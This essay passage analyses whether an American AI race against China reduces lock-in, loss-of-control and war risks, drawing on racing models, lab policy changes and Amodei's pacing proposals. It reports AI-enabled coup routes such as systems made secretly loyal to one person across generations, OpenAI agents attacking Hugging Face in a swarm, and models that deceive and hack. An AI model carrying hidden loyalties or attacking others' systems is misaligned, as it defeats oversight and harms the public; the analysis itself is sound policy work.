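Racing prevents lock-in only if it changes who wins. If the United States would stay ahead anyway, racing adds danger without preventing lock-in. The same is true if China is going to steal the decisive model, and a faster American programme would then mean that China steals a better model.

The ChinaTalk analysis has the most useful figures on how American policy affects the lead, drawn from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation closes about half of that lead, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch measures. The evidence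 on distillation is thin, so the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds.

These figures imply that a lead grows slowly with compute. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if they all add equally to the lead, each adds a little over three months. Halving American laboratories' compute would then shorten their 13-month lead by only about three months, and doubling it would add about the same.

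When American laboratories move faster, they also help Chinese laboratories advance. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who keeps up with much less effort by riding close behind another. They learn from the answers of American models, buy training data for less a few months after American companies have paid full price, and adopt techniques that others have already shown to work. Each stronger model that an American company releases gives them a better one to learn from. The analysis therefore concludes that delaying the release of new models would probably preserve the real gap and might even widen it. Restricting the compute that American laboratories use would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. The author sees this as a reason to think that the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

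The measures that would widen the lead most don't require racing. Anthropic recommends closing loopholes in the chip controls, blocking distillation, and promoting exports of American AI. Distillation happens on a large scale. One campaign that Anthropic disclosed, by Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests new safeguards have cut the data such campaigns collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

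How much lock-in racing prevents therefore depends on what the United States would do instead. If it would otherwise stop alone for several years, racing could easily change who wins. In his September essay, Amodei wants democracies to slow down only as much as their lead allows. If the alternative is to hold China back with controls and slow down within that limit, the United States probably stays ahead either way, and racing prevents very little. If the alternative is a verified agreement, racing helps mainly when the agreement would collapse and China would come out ahead. China's reaction to an American race could change all of these estimates.

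A supporter of racing can reply that estimates based on past progress will be useless once AI does most of the research. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". If an intelligence explosion is close and fast, he could be right, but then somebody should be able to say how many months would be enough. Qian put that question to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down, and none seemed to have a clear answer. She infers from the policies on offer that the answer is "the larger, the better". Without a target for its lead, a government cannot tell when racing has stopped preventing lock-in.

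### A dictatorship in the winning country

An American victory prevents lock-in only if America stays a democracy. Katzke and Futerman doubted that it would, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, explains how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over an established democracy. Anthropic and Forethought both start from rulers' dependence on other people, but Anthropic applies this point to the Chinese Communist Party, while Forethought applies it to any head of state, general or chief executive who controls advanced AI.

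Forethought describes three ways AI could help a leader or small group seize power. First, a leader could openly insist that AI systems obey him. In one scenario, tension with a rival power leads an army to hurriedly replace soldiers with robots. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if they conflict. Second, the head of an AI company could have his AI researchers make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until the systems reach the army. Third, a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into military robots. Controlling part of the army might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

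All of this requires AI far beyond today's, and established democracies have rarely had coups. Unlike China's leaders, democratic leaders also face courts, elections and a press that can expose them. So lock-in is presumably more likely if China wins than if the United States does. But changing the winner reduces the risk only by the difference between the two, and racing may increase the American risk. Forethought warns that competition can push armies into adopting AI without proper safeguards. It also thinks the danger is much higher if a single project is far ahead of all others, which a government-run race would probably produce.

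Forethought thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them begins now. It wants AI systems that refuse to help with coups, independent audits for secret loyalties, and several competing suppliers of military AI, so that no one person can direct enough of it to seize power. It would avoid a single central project unless one were necessary to reduce other risks. Some of these measures take time or slow the adoption of military AI, so a government racing to be first has a reason to delay them.

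Some supporters of a democratic lead share the worry. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone will find it difficult to resist the "terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition, and he puts his hope in the American constitution. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* sets limits on democracies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he rejects AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda against a country's own people altogether, and suggests new laws or even a constitutional amendment to prevent them. He also fears that a drone army would need so few "fingers on the button" that a handful of people could command it. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has a contract worth up to $200 million with the American defence department. It doesn't think the contract fundamentally contradicts his limits, but it thinks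 Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy at home.

If superintelligence could overcome every rival, either China or an American who seized it could use it to rule the world. Fearon notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that if AI had godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with them. If he is right that AI won't have such powers, a Chinese lead is less dangerous abroad, and an American dictatorship would not extend to China or Russia. Aschenbrenner's view of military power therefore makes the outcome of the race more important, but it doesn't show that winning would be safe.

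Some invented figures illustrate how easily this could cancel the benefit. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning without a race and 90% with one, and that lock-in follows 50% of Chinese victories and 15% of American ones. Then k is 22% without a race and 18.5% with one, so racing lowers it by 3.5 percentage points. Now suppose the haste of the race raises the risk of lock-in after an American victory from 15% to 20%. With a race, k becomes 23%, compared with 22% without one. The extra five points of risk apply to the 90% of cases in which America wins, so they add 4.5 points to k, which is more than the 3.5 points gained from the better chance of winning.

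## How racing changes the risk of losing control of AI

People who disagree about racing also disagree about whether it raises or lowers m, the probability of loss of control. Opponents think haste raises it, while supporters of a democratic lead think a long lead would lower it by leaving time for caution. Both arguments start from the observation that people are less careful when a rival is close behind.

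### Why a close race discourages caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

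How much risk a team will accept depends on its enmity towards the others. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity. With an enmity of 0, the teams don't care who wins, so they have no reason to take risks. With an enmity of 1, they think a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher by 0.3. If the leader takes every precaution, the follower can win with any safety level below 0.7. With an enmity of 1 it will do so, because it prefers a 30% risk of disaster to certain defeat. The leader foresees this and lowers its own safety level until the follower has nothing to gain by undercutting it. That level equals the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here it is 0.3, so the leader wins and the chance of disaster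 is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader would choose 0.6 and the chance of disaster would be 40%. With an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader could take every precaution.

A larger lead therefore makes the winner safer, as Aschenbrenner argued, but the same lead improves safety less as enmity grows. Persuading a government that a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control of AI also raises the lead it needs before it can justify being careful.

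Extra teams can also make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, which lies somewhere between 0 and 2, and the enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is one-third with two teams and two-thirds with five. This matters because several American companies are racing each other as well as China. The country may be many months ahead while its leading company is only weeks ahead of the next American one, and the company's temptation to cut corners comes from that smaller lead.

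The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the danger. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, even its own. It rises to a third if each team knows only its own, and to about 42% if each knows both. A careful team that knows nothing still has an even chance of winning, so it gains little by taking a risk. A team that knows it is nearly tied will give up almost all its precautions. When the teams are less hostile to each other, however, full knowledge is sometimes safer than partial knowledge. This suggests that public rankings, which show every laboratory how close its rivals are, could do some harm.

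Nobody knows how many months of work correspond to a lead of 0.3, so these percentages only show the direction of each effect. The model also leaves out commercial reasons for safety. Customers do not want an AI that breaks into other people's computers, so a company would take some precautions even in a tie.

### When the country behind takes the risks

In that model the teams' positions never change, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, lets the state that is behind catch up. Two states compete for a technology that could harm them both, and their technical knowledge grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, build the most powerful version it knows how to make, or build a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster for both sides.

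Enmity again either raises the risk or has no effect. In the paper's example, if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to build it first, whereas Russia might.

Stafford and colleagues disagree with the simpler model about close races. If enmity is moderate, or the state behind has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, that state stays careful, and the risk is lower than in a tie. But if enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it gambles, and the risk of disaster would fall if it caught up. They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to risk getting caught cheating, and those far behind give up, but one who is only a little behind may see a shortcut as the only way to win. The leading state may then take more risks too, partly to finish before its rival does something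 reckless.

If Chinese developers respond to an American lead by testing less, m can rise no matter how careful American laboratories are. The present lead of roughly seven to nine months could easily fall in the dangerous middle, since it is small enough for China to hope to catch up. In that case, adding two or three months to the lead might raise m, while adding two years might lower it. But China would have to want to win badly enough to accept the risk of testing less, and Rendall and colleagues found no clear public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

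Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose a state can use a powerful system with a 20% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 2% chance, and it chooses the weaker one. If researchers cut the 20% to 8%, the state may decide that the powerful system is safe enough, and the risk it takes rises from 2% to 8%. The research lowers this state's risk only if it brings the powerful system below 2%. In a more hostile race, the state would have used the powerful system from the start, so the same research would cut the risk from 20% to 8%.

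Safety research is therefore most reliably useful in a hostile race, which is when governments and companies feel they have the least time for it. Supporters of racing who expect a bitter contest with China have a particularly strong reason to fund it.

### What competition has done to testing and promises

Companies have already shortened tests under pressure. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models for dangers, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

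That same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety requirements for dangerous capabilities. The new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than its competitor's. Even with those conditions, a less careful competitor can influence how careful OpenAI is.

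In February 2026, Anthropic changed a more important promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy's commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Opponents of racing can reasonably say that competition weakened the promise. Supporters of a lead can point out that the new policy allows caution when the company is ahead. Under Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, one would expect both that competition weakens such promises and that a lead leaves room for caution.

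Competition with China also affects government regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the contest to argue for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. It quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk was China winning global dominance. If such arguments delay testing requirements that would have applied to every American company, they raise m even if no engineer decides to cut corners.

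But companies have sometimes paused training. In August 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after further incidents and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI paused while its competitors were free to continue, which the simple model would not predict.

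The model includes no warnings, which probably explains the difference. A team in the model finds out whether its AI is dangerous only after it has won, whereas OpenAI's engineers saw their agents attack another company months before anyone thought such agents could do irreparable damage. Pauses of this kind can keep m low as long as failures appear early and people notice them. They help much less with a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

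Many people inside the companies want to slow down before another failure. The Institute for Progress notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) supports the employees' letter and raises the concern that market competition and the need to pay their debts are driving the two leading companies. These employees might well accept a slowdown that binds everyone, but that doesn't mean their companies would slow down alone.

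### Spending a lead on safety

Supporters of a democratic lead see the same pressures and conclude that someone careful should get far ahead. Aschenbrenner's idea of "cashing in" a lead is the clearest version of this argument. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, has also proposed building a lead and then using the extra time for safety work. Anthropic makes the related claim that a close race discourages caution.

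Both models partly support the claim. A large enough lead lets its holder take precautions without losing, as long as the follower doesn't gamble. But the models only cover a lead that already exists. They don't show that sprinting to get one is worth the risk from low safety levels during the sprint.

The lead must also belong to whoever decides how careful to be. If five American companies are level with one another and eight months ahead of China, a company that stopped for six months would still be ahead of China but would lose its place to an American competitor, which might be less careful. The companies can use the national lead to be more careful only if they slow down together, either by agreement or because the law makes them.

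A delay also does nothing by itself. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* names three factors in developing AI safely: progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risks, and capability restraint, which means holding back the development of stronger AI. (Carlsmith, a philosopher, works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) Restraint helps if people use the time to improve the other two. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory and toy experiments, so a pause then would have given them time but little to study. If safety researchers always need the strongest current systems, holding those systems back could slow safety research too.

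### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei takes this objection seriously. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of that era's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act as agents, deceive and hack, so researchers can now learn from them both how to build AI well and what goes wrong when it is built badly. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment.

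Two developments changed his mind about the pace. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face in a coordinated swarm. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of infected computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

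He proposes three steps:

- Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

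Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The second step would let companies use a national lead that none of them could use alone. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use the time to improve day-to-day operations, work on alignment, test more, and study what happens inside AI models (interpretability).

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Chip controls can reconcile the two aims, but only slowly. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei expects the controls and better security to widen the lead over the next three to five years, while the swarm he fears could arrive in six to twelve months. American companies would therefore have roughly their current lead during the period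 that worries him most.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law based on the general idea. He still thinks that stopping or pausing the development of AI is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants the government to require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and to limit the speed of development in two ways. According to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay by Mynavi News, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability before using the new model to improve the next one. Regulators could extend the wait, and could also block the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities. His June proposal applied to the release of a model, but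 this one would also cover what companies do with it in their own laboratories, where recursive self-improvement would take place.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps on its own. It postponed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and may postpone it again if security and alignment have not improved enough. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow.

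### What his critics say

Amodei's essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its competitors copy its precautions to attract the same staff and customers. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the strategy isn't worth it, because by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic pushes others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's precautions "woefully inadequate", so getting everyone to copy them would not be enough. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits.

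The disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, though he says good safeguards do solve most problems with today's systems. If the same is true of superintelligence, a moderate slowdown by careful companies might lower m a great deal. If it isn't, the time Amodei wants would not be enough, and the companies' example would mostly encourage others to go faster.

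Mowshowitz agrees with him about China, however. He thinks the United States can slow China in other ways and has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. So even a severe critic of Anthropic's strategy accepts that a lead can be used to improve safety. He objects that Anthropic is using too little of its lead for that purpose.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, makes that objection more bluntly. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he decides in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

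The calculation supports his view of the voluntary wait, but supports his view of the law less clearly. Häggström supposes that AI reaches a critical level after six further generations of models. A voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would then add 84 days. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which depends on Congress, would add 12 to 18 months, within the "year or two" that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits, because engineers and older models would keep improving the next system while the newest one waited.

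### How much time safety work needs

Nobody knows whether we can learn to control superintelligence or how long it would take. The time that people have proposed or companies have actually taken ranges from two weeks to ten years.

| Delay | Length |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps improve the next | 14 days |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining run | At least 6 weeks |
| Wait per model in Amodei's proposed law | About 60 to 90 days |
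| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos | About 4 months |
| Pause that Aschenbrenner imagines for a leader two years ahead | 6 months |
| Extra time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk | 1 to 2 years |
| Delay to superintelligence in the *Plan A* scenario | 10 years |

A lead of seven to nine months would cover any one of the first five, but not a year or two, let alone ten years. American companies could use up the whole lead, leaving no margin against China, and still fall short of what Amodei thinks is needed.

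An American pause may shorten the lead over China by less than the length of the pause, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. A six-month pause might shorten the lead by only three or four months. The lead shrinks least when companies also withhold or restrict access to their strongest models, because Chinese laboratories can still study the best existing model if it stays on sale while training is paused.

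Even so, a national lead is better suited to a well-timed pause of a few months than to a long delay. Such a pause might be enough if researchers already know how to find and repair a particular fault, such as a training method that rewards cheating. If they have no idea how to tell whether a superintelligent system is honest, six months probably won't be enough. A longer delay needs either a much larger lead or an agreement that China keeps.

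### What safety costs

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that safety rules would add only 1% to 2% to developers' costs. If companies took the full 2% out of their computing power, and each halving of American computing power shortens the lead by a little over three months, the lead would shrink by about three days. A government that refused such rules for fear of falling behind China would be risking a great deal to protect a few days of lead.

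Delaying a release sets a developer back much more than buying testing equipment or hiring extra staff. Each week that a finished model goes unused gives competitors a week to catch up, and the best engineers can't improve a model's capabilities while they are working on its security. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's October estimate that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the best example so far of a leader using its lead to delay a release, and it also shows how quickly a lead can run out.

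Independent tests, better monitoring and secure storage for models cost little and would catch many of the faults in today's systems. Developers can adopt these measures without being ahead of China. A long lead matters only for a more expensive measure, which is to stop building stronger systems while researchers work on an unsolved safety problem.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead

Anthropic's delays suggest that a leading company will sometimes give up part of its advantage. A critic at techtrenches.dev doubts the latest delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough, and which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The critic still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a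 delay of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to its competitors and cost it revenue. A public company has to justify that loss to its shareholders. They do not seem to have minded so far. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the second essay, although techtrenches.dev notes that index funds had to buy them that day. But Anthropic also kept releasing models, including two new ones in November. A pause that stopped sales for six months would test investors' patience much more.

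Embedded evaluators could settle some of these doubts by checking whether training stopped and whether researchers used the time as the company had promised. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators. But they can't make a company pause unless a law or an agreement gives them that power.

A government would face different temptations. One that had won its lead by racing would be led by people who had argued for speed, and they would have to pause just as the lead seemed about to bring results. Kumari quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". An official who believes that has little reason to give up months of progress. China might also use the pause to catch up, and the official who ordered it would be blamed.

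A leading country is more likely to use its lead to slow down if it commits to doing so beforehand and lets others check that it complies. A law that requires a pause when a model fails certain tests would help, because officials would not need the courage to order one at the critical moment. But a country can pass such a law without racing first, and doing so would protect it sooner.

### How likely loss of control is

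The size of these effects depends on how dangerous advanced AI is to begin with. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about this in their 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When asked specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI causing such an outcome, respondents gave a median chance of 10% and an average of about 19%.

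Those answers are inconsistent, since a disaster caused by loss of control cannot be more likely than a disaster of the same kind from any cause. Different respondents saw different questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But if a change of wording can double the median, the answers probably reflect general worry more than calculation. The averages are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

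Experienced forecasters have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist in AI risk gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates. Loss of control is broader than extinction, because people could survive under an AI they could no longer correct, so the corresponding figures for m should be somewhat higher.

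The low extinction estimates are somewhat suspect because the same forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This doesn't prove that they also underestimated the danger, but faster progress leaves less time for safety work, so a forecaster who had expected it would probably have given a higher estimate of extinction risk.

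None of these surveys measured how much racing changes m. Respondents predicted the future they expected, which in 2023 already included several companies rushing to build AI, so their answers are closer to the risk with a race than to the risk under a verified agreement. Amodei similarly rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds.

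People who start from different survey estimates could judge the same race differently. If racing raised the risk of losing control by half, someone who starts from the survey's 10% would expect it to add five percentage points, slightly more than the 4.5 points that would cancel the benefit of eliminating Caplan's 5% risk of lock-in. Someone who starts from the superforecasters' 0.38% would expect it to add about 0.2 points and would probably think the race worth running, unless it also made a war more likely.

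## How racing changes the risk of war

Racing could raise w, the probability of great-power war, in two ways. One country might attack another's AI programme to stop it from producing a decisive advantage. Or the race might make a crisis over something else, most likely Taiwan, harder to settle without fighting.

### Why a country might attack early

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why governments fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. A settlement that gave each side roughly what it could expect to win would leave both better off. He thought governments miss such settlements mainly because they have good reason to lie about what they know of their own strength, and because they sometimes cannot commit to keeping a deal.

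A simple example shows how the commitment problem works. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting, win or lose. War is then worth 0.4 on average to each, so both would prefer an equal split. Now suppose one country will soon be strong enough to win nine times out of ten. War will then be worth 0.8 to it, so it will accept nothing less, and its rival will get at most 0.2. The rival can still get 0.4 on average by fighting today. The rising country would promise to keep sharing equally to avoid a war today, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it was strong. Its rival may therefore attack now, even though a lasting deal would have been better for both.

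In this simple version, attacking early is better than waiting when the expected shift in the chance of winning is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the shift is 0.4 and the combined losses are 0.2, so attacking early is better. If each side lost 0.3, the total would be 0.6 and waiting would be better. A full nuclear war would harm both countries more than losing almost any dispute, so almost no shift in power would justify one. A government that attacks a nuclear power must therefore expect the fighting to stay limited, or believe that its rival's victory would be about as bad as destruction.

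### An attack on an AI project

Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to superintelligence. If the first country to build it could disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, those rivals would face about as large a shift in power as possible, and a promise of good behaviour would do little to reassure them. Katzke and Futerman point out that supporters of a lead have given China and Russia clear reasons to worry, such as Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991".

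Some analysts expect an attacker to aim for a limited war. China could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and would need to do only enough damage to cancel the American lead. It might gamble that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a ruined data centre. Having milder weapons could therefore make an attack more likely, because China would expect a smaller response.

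In their view, a country can race without a serious risk of war only if one of three things is true:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing to build it, and there is much less reason to race against them.
- The project is secret. But its electricity use, chip purchases and staff would probably give it away.
- Its rivals think they can win the race themselves. But then the race must be so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

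Guarding laboratories better widens a lead without reducing testing, but it may still raise the risk of war. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up and the United States gains little by going faster. If they can't, China has more reason to use force. A single, heavily guarded site would also be easier to destroy in one attack.

The list leaves out the most common reason countries do not attack each other, which is that they expect the attack to fail or to do them more harm than good. China could understand superintelligence, watch the American project closely, expect to lose the race, and still decide not to attack.

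China might not even want to stop an American AGI project. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that China could choose to be a fast follower. It would let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. This would fit how Chinese laboratories work now, since they already learn a great deal from American models. Under this strategy, an attack would destroy the work China hoped to copy. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

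Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race, in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. That is some evidence that people who accept the argument's premises will act on its conclusion. But the players were thinking about little besides the race, and they would not die if they misjudged the response to an attack, so the game is weak evidence of how often real governments would attack.

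### When RAND expects an attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines what would lead a government to launch a preventive attack. The revised version lists four factors: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much it would cost, and whether leaders think a conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Jack Clark (2025), who works at Anthropic, quotes the list in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

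An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead for a long time. It is much less likely if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because a country that is behind would have time to catch up.

The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. A likely reason is that a country without AGI has to guess what its rival's project will produce, whereas a country with AGI knows what AGI can do, may be strong enough to attack, and can see a rival following a few months behind.

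So the attacker could be the United States. Suppose it won the race by eight months and believed its advantage was decisive but would last only until China built a similar system. American officials would have to decide whether to let China catch up or bomb its data centres. China would have to decide whether to trust the American offer of non-interference that Aschenbrenner recommends. Winning would therefore not end the danger of war, and a narrow win might increase it.

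The risk of war depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Clark warns that advisers who explain how powerful AI could become may help officials prepare for it, but they also make those officials more likely to think an attack is worth the risk. A public programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would convince foreign governments of AI's power far more effectively than any briefing could.

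RAND's main remedy is to make an attack less useful. If a country spreads its AI development over many protected data centres, destroying a few gains the attacker little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and recommend that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

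Mueller acknowledges that such protection is expensive. A government pays for it in advance, it may slow the country's own AI work, and an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected, including the power supply and the researchers. Iran has already bombed data centres, striking Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so during an existing conflict, not to stop anyone from building AGI.

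### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to deter a race through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which each country would watch the other's AI projects and sabotage any that looked like a bid for dominance. A country would begin with hidden cyberattacks and strike data centres only if those failed. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes the idea as a counterpart to mutually assured destruction, the principle that neither side starts a nuclear war because the other would retaliate.

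But nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the danger arrives, when the project might still fail or turn out to be harmless. The proposal therefore asks governments to threaten the kind of preventive attack that would otherwise worry them. If the threat works, it lowers w and slows the race, but if it doesn't, the government that made it has to carry it out or admit that it was bluffing.

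A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it probably won't work, for several reasons:

- Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
- Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.
- There is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a somewhat better model is not.
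- A country that expects to reach superintelligence before the attack comes has little reason to stop.

A supporter of the proposal could answer that limited sabotage can be enough. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for months and no war followed. A hidden attack that spoiled a training run might buy time without forcing the victim's government to respond in public. Mueller notes that such attacks are hard to trace, which weakens the threat of retaliation. That would make limited attacks more likely, and one of them might do more damage than its planners intended. But Iran repaired its centrifuges and had no nuclear weapons, so the case shows only that sabotage can delay a weaker country.

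The proposal also conflicts with RAND's advice to make data centres hard to destroy, because threats of sabotage can deter a country only if its data centres are vulnerable. Protecting data centres would reduce the temptation to attack, but would also remove one of the few things that might discourage a government from racing.

### How a race could worsen a crisis

A war could also begin without anyone planning to stop a rival's AI. The other cause of war that Fearon described in 1995 was private information about strength. This problem becomes more serious when military power depends on AI capability, which is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack could compromise one side's weapons without its knowledge, so both sides could enter a war believing they would probably win.

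In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that the same uncertainty can make governments more careful. A general who cannot tell whether hackers are inside his own systems should be less confident that any complicated operation will work. If both sides are about equally exposed, this doubt could make war slightly less likely. The situation would be more dangerous if only one country had AI that could remove its rival's hackers from its own networks while disabling the rival's communications.

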